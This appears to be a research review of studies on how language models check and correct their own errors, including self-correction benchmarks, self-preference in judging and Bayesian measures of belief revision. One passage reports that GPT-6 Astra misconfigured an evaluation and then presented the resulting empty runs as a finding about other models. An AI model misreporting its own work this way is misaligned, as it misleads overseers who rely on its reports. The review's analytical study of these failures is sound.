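Of the four kinds of unhelpful thought, incorrect thoughts most resemble the uncorrected errors in this report. All the models were bad at recognising them, and much worse at this than at solving the same questions from scratch. Their failure to recover from incorrect thoughts is therefore consistent with an inability to find the error. The gap between recognising a bad thought and recovering from it appears mainly with the other three kinds.

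Even so, the judging test may understate what the models could do with incorrect thoughts. The models were told not to solve the question themselves, which ruled out the most obvious way to check an answer. They were also much better at approving correct thoughts than at rejecting incorrect ones, which suggests a bias towards approval. On the other hand, the incorrect thoughts came from a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, and a model may find the errors it makes itself harder to recognise than those of a weaker model.

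The researchers then tried two ways of prompting the models to check for mistakes. A general instruction to look for mistakes while thinking had almost no effect, changing accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the inserted thought raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect thoughts and full-length misdirecting ones, and by 2 to 13 points for the other types. Even with this addition, the models reached at most about half of their normal accuracy when given incorrect or full-length misdirecting thoughts.

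So the models could recover from some incorrect thoughts that they would otherwise have followed, and a capability limit was not the whole problem. But the phrase "But wait" suggests that something is wrong, and in this experiment the reasoning always contained an error. To learn whether the phrase improves checking or just makes models more willing to change their reasoning, researchers would also need to add it to sound reasoning and count how often the models abandon it.

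### What models do when nobody asks them to check

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied traces that reasoning models had written without any thoughts inserted by an experimenter. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight models on five sets of maths problems, and used another language model to find every place where a trace stated a possible final answer. Human checkers agreed with about 94% of a sample of its findings. Kang and colleagues call the text between one such answer and the next a reflection.

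More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged or replaced a correct answer with another correct one. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's output but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These figures make self-correction look rarer than it was, because most first answers were right and needed no correction. To judge how well models check their answers, one has to look at the cases where the first answer was wrong.

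The published accuracies give a rough minimum for the share of wrong answers each model corrected. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, averaged 81.2% accuracy on its first answers and 84.7% on its final ones. Out of 1,000 problems, that is 812 right at first and 847 at the end, so the model must have corrected at least 35 of its 188 wrong answers, or 19%. It must have corrected more if it also changed some right answers to wrong ones. The same calculation gives minimums of 7% to 17% for the other seven models.

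The rate per reflection is so much lower partly because models confirm the same answer repeatedly. On one of the easier problem sets, Qwen3-8B stated an answer about seven times per solution. If all seven were right, that solution alone would add six confirmations to the count. Errors in extracting the answers could affect the 19% estimate, since the extraction error rate of about 6% is larger than the gain of 3.5 points.

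The models left most of their wrong first answers uncorrected, unless they also changed many right answers to wrong ones. To try to improve on this, Kang and colleagues trained two small models on example solutions and varied the share that contained a successful correction. The chance of a model changing a wrong answer to a right one stayed between about 4% and 6%, whether that share was zero or 100%. They also compared two reasoning models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. First-answer accuracy rose by 4.6 points in one and 7.7 in the other, while the gain from reflection grew by only 0.3 and 0.1 points. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the models to solve problems better rather than to catch more mistakes, although the remaining mistakes may also have been harder to catch.

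Much newer models still fall short in more open-ended work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, and four others on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Their work had faults that a good check might have caught, but the result alone isn't enough to tell whether the models checked their work or could have recognised what was wrong.

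A single failure to identify an error can have several explanations. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra evaluated other models. It set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. It may have been unable to work out the cause, it may never have checked, or it may have favoured an explanation that gave it a result to report and did not blame its own setup. Asking it "How many of the empty runs reached the output limit?" would test whether it could find the cause once it looked in the right place. A correct answer would be evidence against inability, but would not show why it had failed to look before.

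### How much correction the separate abilities allow

Separate measurements of detection and repair give a rough estimate of how many errors a model should be able to correct. Suppose a model makes 100 errors. When an experimenter asks directly whether each answer is right, it recognises 60 of the errors. When the experimenter points out an error, it repairs 80% of them. Its expected rate of detecting and repairing errors is then:

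0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48

The model should be able to find and fix up to 48 errors. But when the experimenter merely asks it to check its work, it corrects 12.

Multiplying the two rates assumes that detection and repair are independent, so that the model is as likely to repair an error it detects as one it misses. But errors that are easy to notice may also be easy to fix. If the model can repair all 60 of the errors it detects, the ceiling is 60. If all 20 of the errors it can't repair are among those 60, the ceiling is 40. The shortfall is large in either case. An experimenter could avoid the assumption by measuring repair only on the errors the model detects.

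The share of errors a model detects limits the share it can correct only when correction begins with detection. Claude 3 Haiku flagged 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1%. Solving a problem again can therefore let a model correct more errors than it detects, and can also hide a failure to act on errors that it did detect.

Each of the three explanations can account for a model making 12 corrections instead of 48, so the shortfall does not yet show a motive. Under a capability limit, the model might be able to locate only a quarter of the errors it detects. The repair test would not reveal this if the experimenter had pointed out where each error was. Under unused ability, a general request to check might trigger a real check on only a quarter of the answers. Under motivated commitment, the model might find the errors but abandon its answer only in the quarter of cases where the evidence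 against it is overwhelming.

The detection rate of 60% may also be misleading. If the model also flags half of its correct answers, a flag is only weak evidence of an error, and the model has good reason not to act on many of them. If the experimenter measured detection on injected errors and correction on naturally occurring ones, the injected errors may have been easier to find.

A fairer comparison would use the same naturally made errors throughout, mix in correct answers, and measure whether the model can locate errors as well as detect and repair them. It would also include a specific but neutral request, such as "Work out each multiplication again", to see how many errors the model corrects when it definitely checks its work. If the model finds errors in its answers but still keeps those answers, neither an inability to find errors nor the lack of a prompt to check explains this well.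 To learn whether the model keeps the answers because they are its own, an experimenter has to change who appears to have written them.

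## The same error attributed to the model or to someone else

Comparing how a model treats its own mistakes with how it treats other people's can test whether it judges its own work more leniently, but the two kinds of work differ in more than authorship. *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, a magazine report in Communications of the ACM, describes a study in which Liangming Pan and colleagues had six models repeatedly criticise and revise their own output. All six favoured what they had generated, and the bias grew with each round. In some cases they rated text more highly because it mirrored their own style, which doesn't require attachment to an answer.

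A model's own mistakes may also be the hardest for it to detect. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models that answer questions about medical images judge their own and one another's wrong answers. Each judgement took place in a new conversation that did not reveal who had given the answer. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a model accepted an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the error was its own. A model that accepted half of other models' errors would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their first answers, they made the same or a compatible error in 79% of cases, apparently because they misread the image in the same way both times.

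*Hard2Verify* (2025) illustrates how a difference in difficulty can look like favouritism. Models checked solutions to difficult maths problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro approved 92.9% of its own correct solutions, compared with as few as 85.1% of another model's, and it was worst at catching errors in its own solutions. It seemed to have a higher threshold for flagging its own solutions. But OpenAI's GPT-5 was also worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been harder to spot.

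Researchers can avoid this problem by placing the same error in the model's turn in one conversation and in the user's message in another, so that the error itself is equally hard to find in both.

### Self-Correction Bench

Tsui built a benchmark on this design from three datasets:

- SCLI5, short for "Self-Correct Like I am 5", has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as the claim that the letter after A is C.
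- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 grade-school maths problems. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 inserted one mistake into the working of each, and a second model confirmed that the mistake led to a wrong answer.
- PRM800K-SC has 448 maths problems with faulty solutions that language models had really produced, though not the models under test.

In the own-error version, the model continues its turn from the end of the faulty text. In the external version, the user's message contains both the question and the faulty text, and the model writes a reply. An error counts as corrected if the model goes on to reach the right final answer. Tsui tested 14 openly available models, none of which wrote a reasoning trace first, and measured what the paper calls the blind spot:

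blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after own errors ÷ accuracy after external errors)

A model that corrects its own errors as often as external ones has a blind spot of 0, and one that corrects only external errors has a blind spot of 1. If a model corrects no external errors, the blind spot counts as 0, because nothing suggests that it could have done better.

For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was not one of the 14, corrected 259 of the 286 errors in the trivial questions (0.906) when they were in the user's message, but only 132 (0.462) when they were in its own turn. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.462 ÷ 0.906, or 0.49. There were therefore at least 127 questions that it could answer but got wrong when the error was in its own turn.

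The 14 models had an average blind spot of 64.5%. The table gives their average accuracies. Its last column applies the formula to those averages, so its values do not exactly match the 64.5% average.

| Dataset | Error in user's message | Error in model's turn | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 45% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 68% |

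The size of the blind spot varies widely between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, so it had almost no blind spot there, while two of the Qwen3 models corrected 0.4%. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model from Anthropic, had an average blind spot of 41.4%. On the trivial questions, it corrected 99.7% of the errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own turn. The effect also appears on non-mathematical tasks. Four models had an average blind spot of 62.8% on two of these, logical deduction and keeping track of shuffled objects.

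A model can have a large blind spot even if unused knowledge doesn't explain most of its failures. The formula divides by external accuracy, so it ignores the errors a model can't correct in either position. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a blind spot of 89% on PRM800K-SC, but it corrected only 18.1% of the external errors there, or about 81 of 448. It left about 439 errors uncorrected in its own turn, and it also failed to correct at least 358 of those when they came from the user. A capability limit could therefore still explain most of its failures.

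Reasoning models generally had small blind spots, and some had negative ones, meaning they corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for instance, corrected 91.6% of its own errors on GSM8K-SC and 88.9% of the user's. The smaller model in the worked case had a large blind spot on the trivial questions, but its blind spot was 13% on GSM8K-SC and close to zero on PRM800K-SC.

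The Qwen3 models are useful for comparison because the same network can answer with or without a reasoning trace. Averaged over the three datasets, Qwen3-14B corrected 11.7% of the errors in its own turn without a trace and 84.3% with one. Its stored knowledge was the same in both modes, so either the trace allowed additional computation that it needed, or thinking mode triggered a check that the other mode did not.

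### Errors the models made themselves

All of these errors came from an experimenter or another model. Tsui also tested whether the result holds for errors that models make themselves. Tsui collected mistakes that three small models (7 or 8 billion parameters) had made and left in their own answers, then showed each model its own mistakes in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source of the test problems.

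The blind spot formula is useless here because the sample contains only errors that the model failed to correct in its own output. Accuracy after own errors is zero by construction, and the formula gives 1 if the model corrects even a single external error. Tsui therefore treats the share of errors that the model corrects in the user's message as a lower bound on the share it had the knowledge to catch. When the model doesn't correct an error there, it may lack the knowledge, or it may fail to use it there too, so the true share could be much higher than 10.8%.

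It is not a lower bound on the effect of ownership, though, because some corrections would probably have occurred on any second attempt. The models had already failed once on every error, and the external version gave them another attempt with different wording. To isolate ownership, an experimenter would have to give the model an equal second attempt in its own turn.

With that caution, the low figures fit the results of Jin and colleagues. Models seem to struggle with many of their natural errors wherever those errors appear. Self-Correction Bench shows that models can fail to correct errors even when they have the knowledge to do so, but its 64.5% figure does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

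### Ratings of a model's own code

In March 2026, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, reported a version of the experiment in which the models really had written the work they judged. The models proposed patches, or changes to code, for problems from real software projects, and the projects' own tests determined whether each patch worked. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common and plausible. Each model then rated how correct its patch was on a ten-point scale, in one of three settings:

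- in a new conversation, with the patch in the user's message
- in a later turn of a conversation where the patch appeared as the model's own earlier output
- in the same response in which it wrote the patch

They measured how well the ratings separated passing from failing patches using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation. It fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared in the model's earlier turn and to 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same response. Ratings of failing patches rose more than ratings of passing ones.

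The position of the patch alone doesn't explain the drop. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the formats that presented them as Claude's own, AUROC stayed at 0.99. Across pairs of models, ratings rose most when the same model had written and rated the patch.

Khullar and colleagues also tried stating who wrote the patch while leaving it in the user's message. Each model's average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point, whether the prompt named that model, another model or nobody as the author. Giving a model more hidden reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. Both tests used ratings of how harmful code was, so they are only indirect evidence about ratings of correctness.

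AUROC measures sensitivity independently of the criterion. If the evidence for passing and failing patches follows two normal curves with equal spread, then d′ = √2 × z(AUROC), which gives about 3.3, 2.0 and 1.7 for the three settings. A stricter criterion alone could not produce this drop, because if a model raised every rating of its own code by the same amount, the patches would stay in the same order and AUROC would not change.

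But that argument assumes that the scale has no upper limit. Suppose two failing patches would get 4 and 8 in a new conversation, and two passing patches would get 9 and 10. These scores separate the two groups perfectly, so AUROC is 1. If the model adds two points to everything it wrote itself, but the scale stops at 10, the failing patches get 6 and 10 and both passing patches get 10. One failing patch now ties with both passing ones, and AUROC falls to 0.75. A uniform bias can therefore look like a loss of sensitivity and raise the scores of failing patches the most. Good patches presumably scored near the top to begin with, so this may explain some of the effect that Khullar and colleagues found.

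If the loss of sensitivity is real, it could have more than one explanation. A simple capability limit is unlikely, because the models could tell good patches from bad almost perfectly in a new conversation. A model would tell them apart less well if it checked only some of its own patches, as in the earlier invented case of a check that runs half the time. The same would happen if a motive led the model to look harder for reasons to approve its code than for reasons to reject it.

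AUROC also doesn't measure how readily a model approves work, and Cacioli points out that two models with the same AUROC can have very different criteria for doing so. A developer who merges every patch that the model rates 8 or higher needs to know how many failing patches get those ratings. In *Hard2Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4 called most solutions correct, whoever had written them. Comparing its approval rates for its own and others' work would reveal little favouritism, even though the model would be a poor reviewer of both.

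GPT-5 is a reasoning model, so its result seems to conflict with the small blind spots that Tsui found in such models. The most likely reason is that the models did not write the text in Self-Correction Bench themselves. The effect also mostly disappeared in the code correctness experiments when someone else had written the code. There may be two separate effects: models that don't write a reasoning trace leave errors in their own turn uncorrected even when someone else put them there, while models with or without a trace are lenient towards work they did produce.

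### Telling a model whose work it is

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) found that stated authorship played a larger role. To get material without a recognisable writing style, the researchers gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence story elements, covering events, characters, settings and style, and had each model repeatedly choose the 20 that would make the best basis for a story. The same ten models then rated the 300 selections for originality, coherence and two other qualities on a seven-point scale.

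Without labels, the models showed no general preference for their own selections once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. Before these adjustments, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average ratings than they gave other models', but some models made better selections, which most judges rated highly.

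For the labelled test, they paired each judge's own selections with others that it had rated almost equally. The prompt then described a selection either as the judge's own or as another language model's, and each description was true half the time. Judges rated a selection 0.43 points higher on average when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's. The selection's true source had almost no effect (0.02 points), and false labels changed the ratings as much as true ones.

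All ten judges rated work higher when it was labelled as their own (the self-label) than when it was labelled as another model's (the other-label). Compared with their ratings of unlabelled work, six judges gave higher ratings under the self-label and lower ratings under the other-label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their ratings under the self-label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings under the other-label. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its ratings under both labels, but more under the other-label.

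Grok 4.3 and the smaller of the two Qwen judges rated their own selections well below other models' when the source was hidden, but both raised their ratings when the work was labeled as their own. A label could in principle be useful evidence if a judge had reason to rate its own selections higher, but that does not fit the ratings these two judges gave without labels.

The conflict with Khullar and colleagues is partly about what counts as a small effect. They treated half a point on a ten-point scale as little change, but it is proportionally similar to 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. They were comparing it with the much larger effect of having written the code in the same conversation. The tasks also differ, because a careful reader can find the error in a failing patch, whereas a list of story elements does not determine whether it deserves a 4 or a 5. A label can therefore influence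 the story rating more.

When Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled test on research proposals, the self-label raised overall ratings by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. It raised ratings of novelty but lowered ratings of feasibility. Results for code vary between models. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a statement of authorship affected the judgements of a DeepSeek model but had no detectable effect on those of another model, MiMo.

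Because story selections have no right answer, this study cannot measure sensitivity. The labels shifted ratings by about the same amount regardless of the true author, which resembles a change of criterion. This is good evidence that the idea of ownership can bias a judgement, but it does not show whether the same bias would make a model accept a line of arithmetic that it could recognise as wrong.

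### What else could produce the gap

Missing knowledge cannot explain the gap in Self-Correction Bench, but the two versions of each error differ in more than ownership.

If a user writes that 1 + 1 is 3, the model has to reply, and a correction is the natural reply. When "The answer is 3" ends the model's own turn, the question already has an answer and the most likely next step is to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the position in the conversation, because the two always change together, and limits the paper's claims to conversational role rather than authorship.

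In the external version, a model may also succeed without detecting the error, by solving the problem again from the start. Half of the trivial questions ask which of two numbers is larger or smaller, so a model can get them right just by contradicting the user. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model contradicts users who are right.

Models also tend to defer to users, which should have the opposite effect and make them less likely to correct a user's error. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added false claims to multiple-choice questions that four frontier models could answer correctly. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. Attributing an error to a stranger instead of the user might therefore produce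 an even larger gap.

Shapira and colleagues also found that models followed a claim more often when the prompt gave its source a better record of accuracy. A model may treat its own earlier text as a source with a good record. If the model is usually right, this would justify requiring stronger evidence before it flags an error in its own work. It would not justify accepting that 1 + 1 is 3, because the evidence against that claim outweighs any plausible record.

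A model may not process text injected into its turn as its own. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five models read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model predicted the next token with more certainty when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. In a comparison across model sizes, this difference was nearly absent at about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. When asked, models could also report that somebody had inserted text into their turn. If models examine unfamiliar text more closely, experiments with injected errors understate how readily they accept their own errors.

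An experiment in *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) is consistent with this. Song inserted 150 errors into 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. A single review in the conversation that had produced the work scored 27.1% on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were right. A review in a fresh conversation scored 28.6%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model may not have protected the inserted errors as it does its own, though the scores are so low that both reviewers plainly had trouble finding them.

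A learned habit would produce the gap without any preference for the first answer. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "But" and "However", in datasets that developers use to train models to answer questions. The median example contained none in five datasets without reasoning traces, but the medians were 30 and 170 in two datasets from reasoning models. A model trained on few examples of corrections partway through an answer would be unlikely to produce one, whatever the answer is. On GSM8K-SC, the models used such words almost three times as often after a user's error as after the same error in their own turn. Tsui also found that retraining, changes to the model's internal state and adding "Wait" can each shrink the gap, which is easier to explain if the models already had the ability to correct themselves but weren't using it.

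A model that merely fails to look for errors should readily accept a good correction from someone else, while a model attached to its own work should resist it. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as to include a certain word or avoid commas. A program confirmed that each draft broke the instruction and that a proposed edit fixed it. Either the model that wrote the draft or a model from another family then decided whether to accept the edit, without knowing that the program had approved it.

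Across 85 drafts from four model families, the model that wrote a draft rejected 15.3% of the good edits to it, while other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to 2.7) gives no sign that models defended their own drafts, although a small effect could have gone undetected. A classifier found that 38 of the 39 reasons models gave for rejecting edits to their own drafts concerned a flaw in the edit rather than a preference for the original. Stated reasons are weak evidence of real ones, but these are consistent with the rejection rates.

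The comparison is imperfect because the author and the other reviewer were different models. Across the four families, the author models' rejection rates ranged only from 13.7% to 17.5%, while the other reviewers' ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%, so the gap within each family mostly reflects how strict the other reviewers were. Guey and Bougault also avoided frontier models, which make too few errors of this kind to study.

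Even so, this is the most direct evidence here on whether models cling to work they produced themselves, and it favours unused ability over motivated commitment. Its main weakness for this question is that correcting a missing word or a stray comma doesn't require a model to abandon a conclusion. A model might make such corrections easily and still hold on to an answer it reached by reasoning. To find out, researchers need to present evidence against such an answer and measure whether the model's confidence falls as far as it should.

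## Changes of mind compared with an ideal reasoner

Bayes' rule gives the confidence a reasoner should have in a claim after seeing new evidence, based on their earlier confidence and on how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Strong evidence should change that confidence a lot, and evidence equally likely in both cases should not change it at all. Because the rule gives an exact figure, researchers can use it to tell whether a model revises its confidence too little or too much.

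Suppose a model is 80% sure that B is the right answer to a question with two options. An adviser who is right 70% of the time picks A. The adviser would do so 30% of the time if B were right and 70% of the time if A were right, so the model's confidence in B should become:

(0.80 × 0.30) ÷ (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The model should be less sure but should still answer B. If the adviser had picked B, the model's confidence should have risen to 0.56 ÷ 0.62, or 0.90. Disagreement should lower this model's confidence by 0.17, while agreement should raise it by only 0.10, so reacting more to criticism than to support is not in itself a bias. In general, the model should keep its answer whenever its initial confidence is higher than the adviser's accuracy.

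### Showing or hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, compared several models with this standard. Their main subject was Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which answered 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities. One asked whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The model got about three-quarters of such questions right. Each trial had three steps:

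1. The model chose an option. The researchers took its confidence from the probabilities it gave to "a" and "b", after rescaling them to match how often it was right.
2. A second prompt repeated the exchange, either with the model's answer visible or with "xx" in its place.
3. The same prompt passed on advice from another language model, with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was blank. The model then gave its final answer.

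The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could pair every question with every kind of advice. Hiding the model's answer removed it completely, because the text is the model's only record of the conversation. People remember what they chose, so this comparison is impossible with them.

Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its earlier answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the advice opposed that answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. With its answer visible, Gemma changed it only when the advice disagreed. With the answer hidden and no advice, it gave a different answer about 12% of the time, judging from the averages, because it picks words with some randomness and is sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

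The confidence figures are more informative because they measure how far the model was from the ideal. The table gives the average difference between the model's final confidence in its first answer and the correct confidence under Bayes' rule.

| Advice | Answer hidden | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

Without advice, the model had learned nothing new, so its confidence should have stayed the same. Its confidence did stay the same when its own answer was hidden, but rose by 0.21 when the answer was shown. This is choice-supportive bias, and a capability limit does not explain it, because the model had the same knowledge of cities in both cases.

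The figure of −0.30 shows the opposite error. When the answer was hidden and the adviser disagreed, the model's confidence fell about 2.6 times as far as it should have. In the worked example, a fall that large would take confidence in B from 0.80 to about 0.37, and the model would switch to A. When the adviser agreed, the model's confidence rose only 1.1 times as far as it should have.

An average of ratios can mislead when the ideal change is close to zero, but the model also overreacted by another measure, the confidence above which it usually kept its answer. It was more likely than not to follow an adviser with 50% accuracy, which is no better than a coin flip, unless its own confidence was above 0.77. The threshold was 0.92 for advisers with 60% accuracy and 0.96 for those with 70%. The three thresholds should have been 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70.

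The calculation assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's. According to the prompt, both had trained on the same data, so they might share mistakes. But that wouldn't justify the overreaction to weak advisers. If two models tend to make the same mistakes, the more accurate one is even more likely to be right when they disagree.

When the model could see its own answer and the adviser disagreed, the two errors partly cancelled, leaving its final confidence only 0.09 too high. This was much closer to the ideal than when the model could not see its answer, although the drop in its change rate from 85.0% to 39.2% might, on its own, look like stubbornness.

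Kumaran and colleagues found the same bias in three other models, though its effect under opposing advice varied.

| Model | Reduction in changes of mind when answer shown (points) | Changed under opposing advice, hidden | Changed under opposing advice, shown | Overreaction to opposing advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.6 times |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.4 times |
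| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.4 times |
| o1-preview | 24.5 | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measured |

With no advice, GPT-4o changed its answer 0.7% of the time when the answer was visible to it and 35.2% of the time when it was hidden. But when the advice opposed its answer, the model usually switched in both cases. A fifth model, from DeepSeek with 7 billion parameters, changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it, so the researchers did not analyse it further.

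These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the size of the bias may depend on the set-up. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025) found that the bias varied greatly with prompt wording and with how much of the context the experimenters kept. It grew when the agents perceived themselves to be in control, and may be weaker in larger models.

### What the controls rule out

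Gemma might have copied the visible answer without reading the question again. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even, a task on which it made no mistakes, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. It changed 74.5% of the wrong answers but only 8.8% of the right ones, which rules out blind copying on easy questions. A partial tendency to copy could still have had some effect on the latitude questions, where the model was less sure.

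Another possible explanation is that the model gives more weight to text in the conversation than to knowledge stored in its network. It has to recall a city's latitude, but it can read its earlier answer. To test this, the researchers invented cities with four-letter names and put 400 of them in the prompt with their latitudes. Even with these facts in the prompt, the model changed its mind less often when it could see its earlier answer (17.2%) than when it could not (33.2%). The gap is slightly smaller than in the original experiment, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the difference is statistically significant. The model also got only 76% of these questions right, so it apparently found it hard to look up a city among 400. Its earlier answer may still have had an advantage because it was easier to find and read.

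In the last control, the prompt attributed the original answer to another language model of similar size. The model then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so the bias had disappeared. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency, and that the model irrationally sticks with an answer only when the answer is its own.

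But the new prompt also included a statement that the other model's accuracy was unknown, and the original prompt had no such statement about Gemma's own answer. The control therefore changed both the author and the information given about the author's reliability.

Models do respond to information about an adviser's reliability. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models received conflicting advice on yes-or-no questions from a person and another language model. When the models changed their answers, they moved towards the person's answer 91% of the time if the prompt called that person an expert, but only 40% if it called them a friend. Gemma may have ignored the other model's answer because it had no evidence that the answer was reliable.

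### Self-consistency or double counting

The model may instead be treating its earlier answer as evidence. Kumaran and colleagues suggest this at the end of their paper, where they describe visible answers as proxies for the evidence that produced them. Bem gave a similar account of people who called a dull task enjoyable and inferred from this that they must have liked it.

A rough calculation shows how much of the bias this could explain. Suppose the model is 75% sure of an answer and treats its earlier choice as advice from an independent source that is right 75% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives 0.5625 ÷ 0.625, or 0.90, a rise of 0.15. The average rise was 0.21. To go from 0.75 to 0.96, the model would have to treat the source as right about 89% of the time, which is more than its 75% accuracy justifies.

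Even a rise of 0.15 would be a mistake. The earlier answer came from the same network and the same knowledge as the present judgement, so treating it as further evidence is double counting. Whether the cause is double counting or a drive for self-consistency, the model favours an answer because it has already given it, which is motivated commitment in the broad sense. But double counting doesn't require a goal of staying consistent, and it should depend on how reliable the model takes its earlier answer to be. If a prompt told the model that its earlier answers to such questions were right only half the time, double counting should stop, while a drive for self-consistency should persist.

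A model's earlier answers also influence its answers to questions they do not settle. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) planted "Yes" or "No" as a model's answer to a question such as whether chess is a sport, then asked a different question about chess. In tests of 22 open models, the planted answer affected the next one. Armstrong treats the planted answer as a form of evidence, which it was in the main version of the experiment, because the prompt told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey. Someone who calls chess a sport probably holds other views that go with it, so a good simulation of that person should change its next answer accordingly.

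The attribution control also appears to conflict with Khullar and colleagues' finding that ratings depend heavily on whether the work appears in the model's own turn, but barely on a statement of authorship. However, Khullar and colleagues added the statement to code in the user's message, whereas Kumaran and colleagues seem to have left the answer in the model's turn and denied that the model wrote it. Both results could be correct if a model treats work in its own turn as its own unless told otherwise. Tsui's experiment doesn't settle this, because it moved errors between turns without naming an author. A better test would vary the position, the named author and the stated accuracy independently. If the model still favoured its own answer over another model's when both had a stated accuracy of 75%, ownership would be the likely cause.

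### Keeping an answer after the facts change

Other experiments changed the facts or let a user object, and their results do not point to a general attachment to first answers. *DERELAB* (2026) measured how often models keep their first prediction after new information changes the correct answer. On default reasoning, where a general rule holds unless there is an exception, GPT-5.1 kept its prediction in 43% of conversations and GPT-5-mini in 2%. But on inheritance problems, where members of a category take on its properties, GPT-5.1 kept its prediction in only 5%. A general attachment would probably have affected both kinds of problem, so GPT-5.1 may have particular trouble with exceptions.

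*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) compared conversations that ended in a right answer with those that ended in a wrong one. Models stuck to their previous response about equally closely in both. Attachment could explain this, but a model that never rechecks its earlier work would behave the same way.

A reasoner should also change its mind less often when it was more confident at the start, and Gemma did. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) reports the reverse in conversations with users, where models defended low-confidence answers and gave up high-confidence ones. One possible reason for the difference is that Gemma's prompt stated how accurate the adviser was, whereas a user's objection usually comes with no such figure, so the model has to guess how much weight to give it.

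### The Martingale Score

Bayes' rule gives an exact target only when researchers know how strong the evidence is, and nobody can put such a number on each argument in a reasoning trace. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, therefore tested a weaker requirement. If a reasoner expects to be surer of a claim after thinking about it, they should already be surer now. An ideal reasoner's current belief therefore gives no hint of whether the belief will rise or fall. In statistics, this is the martingale property:

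E[change in belief | opening belief] = 0

To measure departures from it, He and colleagues fit a straight line to many questions:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × opening belief + error

The Martingale Score is the slope, β₁, which is zero for an ideal reasoner. A positive score means that the higher a belief starts, the more it tends to rise, so reasoning pushes high and low beliefs further apart. He et al. call this belief entrenchment.

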